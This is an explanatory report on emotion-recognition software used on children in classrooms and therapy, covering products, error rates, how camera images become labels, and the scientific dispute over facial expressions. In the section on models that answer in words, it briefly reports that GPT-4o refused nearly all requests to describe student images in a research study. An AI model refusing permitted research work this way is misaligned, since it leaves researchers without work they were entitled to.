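# Emotion Recognition Used on Children in Therapy and Schools: Safety and Privacy Risks

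## What emotion inference is and where children meet it

Emotion inference is the use of software to estimate what a person feels from signals such as facial expressions, voice, body movements or written text. Children meet it in lessons, therapy, school counselling and toys. The estimate usually goes to an adult, such as a teacher who is told that a pupil looks confused or a counsellor who receives an alert about a pupil who seems low.

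The field has several names. Researchers often call it affective computing, a term that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard introduced, and companies often call it emotion AI. In *The Machine-Readable Child*, a study of Canadian privacy law, Gilad Rosner and Andrew McStay (2025) use the term emotional AI for attempts to use computers to sense, learn about and interact with human emotional life. European Union law uses the narrower term emotion recognition system for AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Since February 2025, it has barred such systems from schools except for medical or safety reasons.

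Education was an early goal of this work. According to McStay's *Automated empathy in education*, Picard and colleagues set out in 2001 to build a learning companion that would track a child's emotional state through a camera and respond to it. By the 2010s, Sidney D'Mello's tutoring program, Affective AutoTutor, used facial coding, body movement and patterns of interaction to detect boredom, confusion and frustration.

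### What the software estimates

Most commercial systems return an emotion category, usually from the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman standardised: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise and fear. Microsoft's Azure service added contempt and a neutral face, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire those labels. Classroom products often need labels that are not on Ekman's list, such as "confused", which is more useful to a teacher than "disgusted".

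Other systems return numbers on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. A furious child and a delighted one both score high on arousal, but the furious child scores low on valence and the delighted one scores high. A bored child scores low on both.

An action unit is a coded movement of facial muscles. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 26 drops the jaw. Two trained observers can replay a video to check whether a child's jaw dropped, but a dropped jaw does not establish that the child was surprised, because children also drop their jaws to chew or speak.

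### What it is not

Facial recognition identifies a person, while emotion inference estimates what the person feels. One device in Chinese schools does both. *已服务超5000所学校！安智科技“小智AI空间站”倾听孩子心声* (周, 2026), a local journalist's report after a visit, describes a small booth with a seat, a keyboard and a screen, sold by the Changsha company Anzhi Technology. The booth scans the pupil's face only to log them in. The pupil then talks with a chatbot or answers questions, such as whether classmates have ever snatched their bag. If the software detects signs of emotional risk in what the pupil says, it alerts the teachers' platform.

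Attention scoring measures behaviour, such as whether a student's head is raised, rather than estimating feeling. In autumn 2026 a screenshot from a lecture hall at Nanjing University spread online. Statistics under the camera images showed 159 students expected, 95 present, and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%, the share of students with their heads raised. China Digital Times's *Translations* (2026) includes blogger Ye Kefei's objection that one student may be concentrating on a textbook while another looks up and daydreams. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that the university replied on 4 November that its system no longer counted the rate, and that several other universities had installed similar systems. The students at these universities are mostly adults.

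In schools, emotion inference is harder to separate from behaviour tracking. Shuanglin Primary School in Chengdu uses cameras to record pupils' behaviour and expressions, and combines the two to score attention and participation, according to a white paper by Alibaba's cloud company that ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* translated. A parent who sees the word "engagement" in a brochure cannot tell from it whether the product infers emotions.

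Diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that a person has a disorder, based on symptoms over time, the person's history and how much daily life suffers. An estimate of a momentary feeling doesn't establish any of this. Screening lies between the two and picks out children whom a professional should see. In autumn 2026, more than 2,000 pupils at Guangping No. 4 Middle School in Hebei province put on sensor headbands and answered questions on a tablet for five minutes. Software combined the sensor readings and answers into an assessment of each pupil's mental state. The city news outlet 邯郸新闻网, in *广平县 率先运用AI技术为学生心理健康“精准画像”* (2026), praised the results as precise and objective but printed no error rates. The county plans to test all its pupils and keep a running mental-health file on each.

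### How to count the errors

Suppliers tend to advertise a single accuracy figure, which leaves out most of what a school needs to know. A hypothetical school has 1,000 pupils, 50 of whom are in distress, and uses software that flags the pupils it scores as distressed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not in distress | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

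Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. So despite fairly high sensitivity and specificity, about seven in ten alerts concern a child who is not in distress.

The reason is that distress is rare in this school. If *p* is the share of children who are in distress, then

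precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If 200 pupils were distressed instead of 50, the same software's precision would be 67%. Its accuracy, the share of all children it sorts correctly, is 89.5% in the table, while a program that never flagged anybody would score 95% on the same children.

The published figures are hard to interpret. The Chinese vendor Lianxin advertises 88.7% accuracy for its distress warnings in a promotional article on the portal 中华网, *2026校园青少年心理健康预警系统厂家盘点与选型参考* (2026). A school cannot work out from that number how many of the warnings are false. At Guanggu No. 9 Primary School in Wuhan, another case from the Alibaba paper, an AI assessment of more than 800 pupils flagged 15 with unhealthy emotional fluctuations and 3 with serious psychological problems. Those counts alone don't show the assessment's precision or sensitivity,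 which would require checking both the flagged and the unflagged children.

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Luján-Mora, 2025) is more informative. It reports 87% precision and 85% recall (sensitivity) for an emotion detector inside the learning platform Moodle. The precision holds only for the mix of emotions in the test data and would fall in a classroom where the emotion in question is rarer.

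### Where children meet it

The best-documented classroom product is 4 Little Trees, which the Hong Kong startup Find Solution AI launched in 2017. While pupils did tests and homework on the platform, the software used the camera on their computer or tablet to measure points on their faces and infer emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also timed their answers, stored their marks, forecast their grades and wrote reports on their motivation. CNN (2021) reported that the number of Hong Kong schools using the product rose from 34 to 83 in a year as the pandemic moved lessons online, and that it cost $10 to $49 per pupil per course.

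Intel developed classroom software that estimated whether a pupil was bored, distracted or confused from the pupil's appearance (facial landmarks, head and upper-body movement, pose), use of mouse and keyboard, and time taken to act. To train it, Intel hired psychologists to watch videos of real lessons and label the emotions they saw, and kept a label when at least two of three agreed. The software therefore learned to reproduce observers' impressions of pupils' emotions. In 2022 Intel and Classroom Technologies, whose program Class ran on top of Zoom, agreed to test it in online lessons. After critical coverage, Intel described the work as a proof of concept with no near-term plans for a product, according to Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022).

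In therapy, most of the effort has gone into aids for autistic children, which may analyze the child or the people around the child. Superpower Glass, which a Stanford University team tested in a trial published in 2019, runs on smart glasses that the child wears. The software classifies a parent's or sibling's facial expression and gives the child a cue. In a 2018 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 35 autistic children in sessions with a small humanoid robot and trained software to estimate each child's valence, arousal and engagement.

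Robots that assess wellbeing are still research projects. In 2022 a University of Cambridge team used a robot to give wellbeing questionnaires to 28 children aged 8 to 13. That study relied mainly on the children's own answers, but the team has also tried to estimate wellbeing from recordings of their speech.

Toys that infer emotion reached families earlier. The American company Embodied began selling Moxie, a companion robot, in 2020. Moxie used a camera and microphones to respond to a child's expressions and speech, and was meant to teach social skills. Embodied announced at the end of 2024 that it was closing, and the robots depended on its servers. McStay and Rosner had already treated such products as a governance problem in *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (2021).

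The newest use is screening a whole school for distress. Chinese vendors offer to do this with the cameras schools already have in corridors, canteens and gateways. One vendor, Anhui Affective Computing Technology, claims to estimate a pupil's emotional state within 30 to 60 seconds from tiny vibrations of the head and neck, and to alert staff, who then retest the pupil at a computer. The claim appears in a second promotional article on the same portal, 中华网's *校园心理健康管理平台技术路线分化* (2026), and deserves the same caution as an advertisement.

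### What supporters hope for

The main argument for these systems is that a teacher cannot watch forty faces at once. Ka Tim Chu, vice principal of a Hong Kong school that used 4 Little Trees, told CNN that the software can monitor every pupil even in a large class. ChinaTalk reports that classes of 56 or more are still common in China, especially in the countryside. Sinem Aslan, a research scientist at Intel, described the company's aim as "one-on-one tutoring at scale". One teacher in an Intel trial reported catching emotional difficulties that the teacher could not have anticipated.

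Supporters also hope to notice trouble earlier. Viola Lam, a former teacher who founded Find Solution AI, did not learn that some of her pupils were struggling until their exam results came in, when it was too late to help. The makers of distress-screening systems similarly argue that pupils fill in a questionnaire perhaps once a year and can hide things in it, whereas a camera gives a reading every day. They add that many Chinese schools have too few counsellors to see every pupil. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued that people are poor at reading faces too, so software need not be perfect to be an improvement.

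There is less evidence that pupils benefit. Lam said that pupils who learned with 4 Little Trees did 10% better in exams, but the platform also tailored exercises to each pupil's knowledge gaps, which could raise scores without the camera. Luján-Mora reports that participation rose 15% and average performance improved 12% after the Moodle detector was introduced. Showing that the emotion labels caused either gain would require comparing pupils on the same platform with and without the labels.

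Asking students directly is a cheaper alternative to inferring their emotions. Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, asks her students to write down the point they found muddiest and then goes over it with the class. Her students can say what confuses them, so the case for inference is stronger for children who cannot or will not say what is troubling them, such as some autistic children and pupils who conceal distress. However, those children also have a harder time correcting a wrong label.

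### How far it has spread

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how widely emotion inference is used on children. Rosner and McStay found that emotional AI is increasingly used in education, toys, games and AI companions. *Emotion AI in the Classroom* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Movahhedi and Bahonar, 2025) describes schools and companies piloting systems that alert teachers to confused or disengaged pupils. It reports that China is furthest along, the United States has experimental pilots and Europe is more cautious.

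Most adoption figures come from the companies selling the systems. Anhui Affective Computing Technology claims hundreds of partner schools, and Anzhi claims more than 5,000 for its conversation-based mental-health package. ChinaTalk warns that official and corporate descriptions of Chinese schools contain a good deal of propaganda, and that the equipment in schools lags behind them. Policy does encourage more AI monitoring in schools. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which four other government bodies co-signed, calls for AI analysis of classroom teaching behaviour, digital profiles of students and devices to help monitor pupils in special education. Schools could do all of these without estimating pupils' emotions.

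The closest thing to an international register of emotion inference in schools is a map of facial recognition in schools, which the campaign group Privacy International published in November 2026. It names schools, vendors and regulatory actions. The accompanying explainer, *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, cites reports of the technology in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia, and a planned attendance system for over 52,000 schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. The group lists gauging pupils' "engagement" among the uses, along with attendance, lunch queues and school gates. Most of these uses only require identifying a child, so the totals would overstate emotion inference if read as a count of it. They also miss some emotion inference, because a headband or a chat booth can estimate a child's mood without recognising a face.

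## How a camera image becomes an emotion label

Most systems that infer emotion from a camera image follow the same steps. A camera records the room, a detector finds the faces, and the software crops and aligns each one. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers, the features. Its last layer, the classifier head, turns the features into one score per emotion. The software then converts the scores to percentages, combines many frames and shows an adult the result. An error at one step carries through to the later ones.

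*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom system tested in a primary, a secondary and a high school in Hanoi, with pupils aged 6 to 18. A small computer in the classroom processes the video, handling up to 50 faces at 25 frames per second. It sorts each face into one of seven categories (Ekman's six emotions plus neutral) and reports one of four states for the whole class: active participation, attentive listening, passive presence or disengaged.

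### Finding and cropping the face

A camera at the front of a classroom captures the front row in detail and the back row as a few blurred pixels. *A Smart Classroom Behavior Analysis Framework* (2026) lists blur at a distance, varying size and pupils blocking one another among the difficulties in crowded classrooms. The Hanoi tests covered distances of up to five metres, and many classrooms are longer. *Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies* (2025) found that its software was accurate where faces were visible, but pupils often hid each other's faces in two classrooms with conventional seating.

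The detector draws a box around each region that resembles a face and gives the box a confidence score. The software keeps the boxes that score above a cut-off. A high cut-off excludes children who look down or rest their chin on a hand, while a low one includes faces on posters.

Baby FaceReader 9, a commercial program for infants, reports "detection failed" when it finds no face and "classification failed" when it finds one but its certainty is below 0.50. According to *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, classification fails when the image is poor, when the head turns more than 30 degrees, or when something covers more than a quarter of the face. An older child bent over an exercise book can easily pass 30 degrees.

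In therapy, the software can lose more frames because the child moves around. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) analysed video of autistic children who played freely near a small humanoid robot while it called their names. The software got a usable face from 39.5% of 48,891 frames and labelled about three quarters of those "neutral" or "happy". The labels don't show how the children felt in the other 60% of frames. The missing frames are unlikely to be random, because a child who is upset by the robot may well turn away from it.

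The Hanoi system has a similar gap. Its algorithm computes the share of each emotion among the faces it detects, so it leaves out a pupil who lays their head on the desk. Omitting the least attentive pupil can make the class score as more attentive.

Next the software crops the face and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A classifier works best on crops like those in its training data. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) compared five freely available facial expression classifiers and found that they did not all crop faces the same way. On high-resolution photographs of children, one model's built-in detector returned unusable crops, so the team had to supply crops from another tool. If a supplier replaces only the detector, the classifier's input still changes, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

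If several children are in view, a system that keeps individual records must also work out which face belongs to whom. *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom* (2021) did this with facial recognition, comparing every face in the video with sample pictures of each student. The study kept only one-second stretches in which detection and recognition both worked smoothly, but a live system that did the same would have gaps in its records. If recognition confuses two pupils, one child's emotion label goes into the other's record. In a therapy room, the extra face may be a parent's or the therapist's. The Hanoi system avoids the problem by reporting only on the class as a whole.

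### From features to scores

The neural network condenses each crop into hundreds of features. These features develop during training, often on a different task, such as telling people apart, and engineers do not choose what each one represents.

The features a model computes from an image can contain little information about emotion. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) examined the features that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, computed for 300 webcam pictures of students. Pictures of the same student clustered together regardless of engagement rating. The features reflected the student's face, the lighting and the background much more than how engaged the student looked.

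Speech causes a different problem because it moves many of the muscles that emotional expressions use. For example, according to *Improving Speech Related Facial Action Unit Recognition by Audiovisual Information Fusion* (2017), pronouncing the vowel in "water" puckers the lips, parts them and stretches the mouth (action units 18, 25 and 27).

For each emotion, the classifier head usually multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and uses the total as that emotion's score. The weights and constants determine the boundaries between emotions such as "surprise" and "fear".

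Hallmen and colleagues tested whether the five classifiers' errors on children came from the features or the head. They kept each network's features fixed, trained a new head on photographs of children, and tested it on other children. All five models improved a good deal. The features had already separated the children's expressions, but the original heads, trained almost entirely on adults, drew the boundaries in the wrong places and tended to label a dropped jaw as surprise. The improvement mostly did not carry over to other collections of child photographs, so a school could not assume that a head retrained on other children would work for its pupils.

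### What the percentage means

A formula known as softmax turns the scores into percentages. If *z*ᵢ is the score for emotion *i* and there are *n* emotions on the list, the share for emotion *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

The exponential function makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. Suppose a head with three categories gives a child's face 2.4 for surprise, 2.0 for fear and 0.5 for happy. If an engineer lowers the constant for surprise by 0.8, its score falls to 1.6 and fear becomes the highest.

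| | Surprise | Fear | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| exp(score) | 11.02 | 7.39 | 1.65 |
| Share | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Score after the change | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| exp(score) | 4.95 | 7.39 | 1.65 |
| Share | 35% | 53% | 12% |

The label changes from "surprised" to "afraid". The child, the photograph and the image features are the same as before.

Softmax divides 100% among the categories on the list, whether or not the right one is there, so the 55% in the first result doesn't mean there is a 55% probability that the child feels surprised. A bored child would still get percentages for surprise, fear and happiness. If the list also included "neutral", with a score of 2.0, surprise would fall from 55% to 40%.

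The percentages also depend on a scale that engineers can adjust. Dividing all three original scores by two, for example, changes the shares to about 45%, 37% and 18%. The order stays the same, but the top label looks less certain. Engineers make this adjustment, called temperature scaling, because softmax tends to be overconfident, as *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) explains. According to *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), a study of software that watches drivers, softmax makes the scores "mimic" a probability function.

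Careful scaling can make the percentages match the hit rate, so that about 55% of the faces that get 55% for surprise carry the label "surprise" in the test data. This match only concerns agreement with labels that somebody assigned, and it holds only while conditions stay like those in the test. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that standard networks become poorly calibrated when the images change, for example through blur. Moving a school's camera or dimming the lights for a projector also changes the images.

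Many systems apply a threshold to the percentages. With a threshold of 50%, the child in the table is "surprised" before the adjustment and "afraid" after it. With a threshold of 60%, the software gives no label in either case. With a higher threshold, the software usually raises fewer false alarms but misses more children.

Software can also use better criteria for withholding a label than the top percentage. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that estimates how much human raters would disagree about a clip, how poor the image is and how much the prediction shifts between parts of the clip. The classifier gives no label when the combined risk is too high.

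### From many frames to one display

At 25 frames per second, one camera records 67,500 frames in a 45-minute lesson, which software has to reduce to something a teacher can use. One method is a majority vote, which gives a clip the label that most of its frames received. If a child looks frightened for three seconds of a one-minute clip and neutral for the rest, the clip is labeled "neutral". Hallmen and colleagues tried selecting the frame with the strongest facial movement instead, but this did not help because the largest movements came from talking and turning the head.

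The Hanoi system uses a weighted average, with weights of 0.5 for neutral, 0.6 for surprise, 0.7 for happiness, 0.75 for sadness, 0.8 for disgust, 0.85 for anger and 0.9 for fear. The software multiplies the share of faces with each label by that label's weight and adds up the results, counting each face in proportion to a confidence score. It then smooths the total over time by adding 70% of the previous value to 30% of the current reading. If a reading covers one minute, the smoothed score takes about two minutes to reflect half of a sudden change in the room. Nguyen and colleagues report that smoothing removed 67% of false switches between states.

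Cut-offs turn the score into one of the four states, but the paper describes them in two conflicting ways. In one passage, a class that scores above 0.64 is in "active participation" and one at 0.58 or below is "disengaged". In another, a class at 0.64 or above is "disengaged" and one below 0.58 is in "attentive listening". The reported scores fit the second version, since attentive classes averaged 0.532 and disengaged ones 0.742.

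Even the second version gives strange results. A class in which every face is happy scores 0.70 and counts as disengaged, while a class of blank faces scores 0.50 and counts as attentive. These scores assume full confidence in every face and leave out the adjustments over time. According to the paper, pupils who take an active part show happiness 65% of the time and surprise 25% of the time. Those two emotions contribute 0.605 to the score and the remaining 10% adds at least 0.05, so a class of these pupils also counts as disengaged. The first version would correctly label that class active, but it would give the same label to a class full of sad and angry faces. The paper reports 88% accuracy for the four states, but a school could not reproduce that figure from the printed rules.

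The middle bands are also only 0.03 wide. In a class of 40, relabelling five faces from neutral to sad raises the score by 0.031, enough to move the class across a whole band.

The teacher sees only the name of an emotional state, not this arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues present the display as an aid for judging the mood of a class, and they concede that anger or sadness may reflect "productive struggle" with a hard problem. When the display labels an individual child "surprised", it doesn't show that fear scored nearly as high or that the face was visible in, say, two frames out of five.

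### Who assigns the training labels

A classifier learns from labeled example images. Some are posed: a photographer asks a person to look afraid, and that instruction becomes the label. For others, raters look at the finished picture and choose a word for it. The classifier therefore learns to predict either the instruction a person was given or, like Intel's classroom software, an observer's guess.

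Observers often disagree about which expression a face shows. In CAFE, a standard test set of 1,192 photographs of children aged 2 to 8 making expressions, untrained adults pick the intended expression 66% of the time on average.

DFEW, a collection of about 16,000 film clips, combines both sources, because ten raters judge the expressions of actors. Developers usually keep only the majority label. As Wang and colleagues point out, a clip on which the raters split 6–2–2 then gets the same label as one on which all ten agreed. They found that four public models were well calibrated on clips where raters agreed, but increasingly overconfident as disagreement grew. They trained their own model on the full vote counts. On new clips, its estimates of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual disagreement (1 would be a perfect match), so software can recover part of the information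 lost by keeping only the majority label.

For the Hanoi system, software proposed the emotion labels and educational psychologists reviewed them, using the coding system for facial muscles. The reviewers' agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that trained people applied the same rules consistently, though starting from the same proposed labels may also have raised their agreement. The researchers surveyed pupils about their interest in each subject, but the pupils did not provide the emotion labels.

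### How engagement scores are built

Engagement is less closely tied to facial expressions than Ekman's emotions are, and no facial movement defines it. Developers therefore have to devise their own engagement scores, and their methods differ.

DAiSEE, a common test set, contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 people taking online lessons. Each clip is rated from 0 (not engaged) to 3 (highly engaged). Very few clips have a rating of 0, including only 4 of the 1,784 in the official test portion. Software trained on data like this has little chance to learn what a disengaged student looks like, and testing on it gives little evidence of whether the software would notice one.

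The 2021 classroom study used a continuous scale from −2 to 2 and divided it into low (up to 0.35), medium (0.35 to 0.65) and high. "Low" covers more than half of the scale, and "medium" covers less than a tenth. A pupil at 0.34 therefore gets the same label as a pupil at −2, but a different label from a pupil at 0.36.

Another approach scores behaviour. Goyal and colleagues used classroom photographs in which each visible student has a behaviour label. They gave 0 points for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing and 3 for raising a hand, and averaged the points over the class. If 20 pupils are labelled as writing and 5 as bowing their heads, the average is 1.6, or "barely engaged". If those five are reading books that lie flat on their desks, the average should be 2.0, or "engaged". A camera may not be able to distinguish reading this way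 from bowing the head, and the "heads-up rate" at Nanjing University had the same problem.

Some researchers try to add context. In *Context Matters*, Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) filmed college students and used one model to name each student's actions over two minutes, such as typing, listening or yawning. A language model then judged whether the student was engaged, partly from what most classmates were doing. Continuous typing could count as engaged if others were taking notes and as disengaged if they were not. This is sensible in many lectures, but it counts against anyone who works differently from the group, such as a pupil who types because of a disability. Experts had labelled 400 of the study's 455 clips "engaged", so a program that always answered "engaged" would be right 88% of the time.

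### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and returns text, with no fixed classifier head for emotions. According to the survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model produces its answer one piece of text at a time, each depending on the image, the instruction and the text so far. It can return a label, a number or a paragraph of explanation, depending on the request. A school or a small supplier can therefore build an emotion reader by writing a prompt, without collecting any training images.

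When a multimodal large language model labels a face, the prompt can set the list of possible emotions, which the head does in an ordinary classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 11,072 face images and listed the permitted emotions in every prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-5 often answered "neutral" when a face was blurry. The Hanoi scheme gives neutral the lowest weight, so labelling blurry faces in the back row as neutral would make the class look more attentive.

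Goyal and colleagues measured how much the wording of the prompt affects a model's ratings. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to rate images of single students from DAiSEE on the four-point scale. When the prompt asked only for a number, the model's answers matched the labels for 5.3% of the images. When the prompt told it to describe the student's behaviour and posture first, its answers matched for 39.0% of the same images, though always answering "engaged" would have matched 35.3%.

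On the classroom photographs, GPT-4o scored 39.1% when the prompt gave only the scale and 67.9% when it described each level. The descriptions listed phones and bowed heads under 0 and raised hands under 3, the same rules used to label the photographs. The higher score shows that the model could recognise these behaviours, but not that they measure engagement. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but whoever writes the prompt still decides what counts as engaged.

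A model can also rate the same image differently from one run to the next. In three runs with a setting that allows some randomness, GPT-4o gave the same rating every time for only 68% of the student images.

When the prompt asked for a description before the rating, GPT-4o refused for about 98% of the single-student images, replying that it could not describe people from photographs. The researchers' program recorded each refusal as a 2, "engaged", and the resulting accuracy was 36%, higher than with either of the other prompts. A school system with the same default would record pupils as engaged whenever the model refused to rate them.

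Vision-language models can also give reasons for a label, such as drawn-together brows or a tense mouth. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this, partly on explanations that other language models had generated. A therapist can check whether the child's brows are drawn together, but the step from the brows to "afraid" is still an inference, even when the explanation is fluent.

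## Whether a child's face shows what the child feels

A label such as "angry" can be wrong because the software misidentified the expression, for example by taking a squint for a scowl, or because the child scowled without being angry. Better training images can reduce the first kind of error but not the second. Psychologists disagree about how closely facial expressions match feelings.

Most of the pictures used in this research can't show whether a face reveals what a person feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that two thirds of the face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 drew on just four sources of pictures, which mostly show people posing. For some of these sets, researchers told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion. The instructions for disgust included wrinkling the nose, parting the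 lips and pulling the lower lip down. People can follow these without feeling disgusted, so a high score on such pictures shows agreement about what disgust looks like, not that anyone read a feeling correctly. The CAFE photographs of children have the same limit.

It is hard to check whether a face matches what a person feels, because bodily measures such as blood pressure do not reliably separate one emotion from another, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers therefore compare the face with the person's own report, an observer's opinion, or the emotion that a situation is supposed to provoke. All three depend on someone's judgement, and a very young child may be unable to give a report.

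### Ekman's view and the 2019 critique

In Ekman's basic emotion view, a few emotions each evolved with their own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or wide eyes and a gasp for fear. Most commercial systems build on this view, according to *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), an opinion piece from the British research institute IFOW.

Under this view, an angry person doesn't always scowl. Ekman and colleagues also introduced the idea of display rules, the social norms about when to show a feeling and when to hide it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists other influences the view allows for, including cultural "accents", differences in people's facial muscles, and attempts to control the emotion itself. On this account, anger produces a scowl, and something else then suppresses or distorts it.

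Barrett and colleagues divided the claim that a face shows an emotion into parts that researchers can test. The predicted expression must be reliable, meaning that people usually make it when they have the emotion. It must also be specific, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise. Both must hold across people, situations and cultures. Reliability and specificity correspond to the sensitivity and specificity of a school's warning system, but here they measure the face itself, so they could be low even if the software read every expression perfectly.

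The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Its main figures for adults come from a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the facial expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32, out of a possible 1.

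Barrett told The Times that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). A later popular article, Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35%, which includes faces that make only some of the movements of a scowl. By either figure, people usually don't scowl when they are angry.

There is much less evidence on specificity, because most studies did not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. To see why this matters, suppose a pupil is angry in 40 of 1,000 observed moments and scowls in 10 of those 40 (25%). The pupil also scowls in 48 of the other 960 moments (5%), perhaps while concentrating or facing a bright window.

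| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not angry | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 58 scowls, about 17%, occur when the child is angry. Software that recognised scowls perfectly and reported "angry" each time would be wrong in about five of six reports and would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments. The 5% rate is invented, and a supplier who believes the true rate is lower would have to measure it in classrooms.

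A Duchenne smile lifts the lips, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people regard it as the mark of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* concludes that no single study establishes these smiles as purely a sign of felt pleasure.

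### Researchers who find more regularity

The strength of the association between an emotion and its predicted facial expression depends on what researchers count. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence at 0.13 when they included only studies that measured the full predicted expression. *Professional actors* cites pooled results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the correlation was 0.31 and the predicted expression appeared in 22% of episodes.

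*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's data. It argues that the association between emotions and these signals is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects that personality and social psychologists have reported.

This is a good argument that emotions influence faces, but a weaker one for reading an individual's emotions from their face. A correlation of 0.31 means that one measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10). That is enough to support a theory about people in general, but it leaves a teacher mostly guessing about a particular pupil. The display-rules explanation doesn't help the teacher either, because a camera can't record a scowl that an angry child has suppressed out of politeness.

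Some defenders of the basic emotion view have revised it. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they now count voice, gaze, head movement, posture and touch among the ways people signal emotion. The revised theory fits the evidence better but gives less support to products that analyse only the face.

The strongest evidence for regularity comes from a much larger study. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed 2,185 short videos to adults, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, and collected 45,231 webcam recordings of their reactions. The viewers reported what they felt by choosing from 34 emotions. The researchers used the viewers' facial expressions to predict the average feeling each video evoked. When they averaged the expressions of everyone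 who watched a video, the predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after a correction for the limited number of viewers. With a single person's recording, the correlations were 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one face captures a share *v* of what the whole group's faces convey about the video, then *N* faces capture

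*Nv* / (*Nv* + 1 − *v*).

Cowen and colleagues found that *v* was 14.5% in the United States and 3.1% in Japan, which gives these shares:

| Faces averaged | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 24% |
| 40 | 87% | 56% |

So there is stronger evidence for displaying a whole class's reaction to a shared event, such as a film, than for labelling one pupil's emotion. But the study's conditions were favourable. The researchers asked viewers to use their faces expressively, because some pilot participants had said they suppressed their reactions. The viewers were also adults, and several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-measuring software.

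The study also compared each person's face with what other viewers of the same video reported, so it measures how well faces indicate the feelings a video usually evokes. These correlations don't show whether a pupil's face would reveal that they found a funny film upsetting, which is the kind of case a counsellor would want to catch.

Other large studies by overlapping groups of researchers measured something different. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found 28 dimensions of meaning that people in six countries attribute to faces. Participants judged expressions they had copied from photographs, so the result concerns what faces convey to observers. An earlier paper by Cowen and others linked expressions to social contexts (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar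 contexts worldwide*), but a context is only indirect evidence of what a particular person in it feels.

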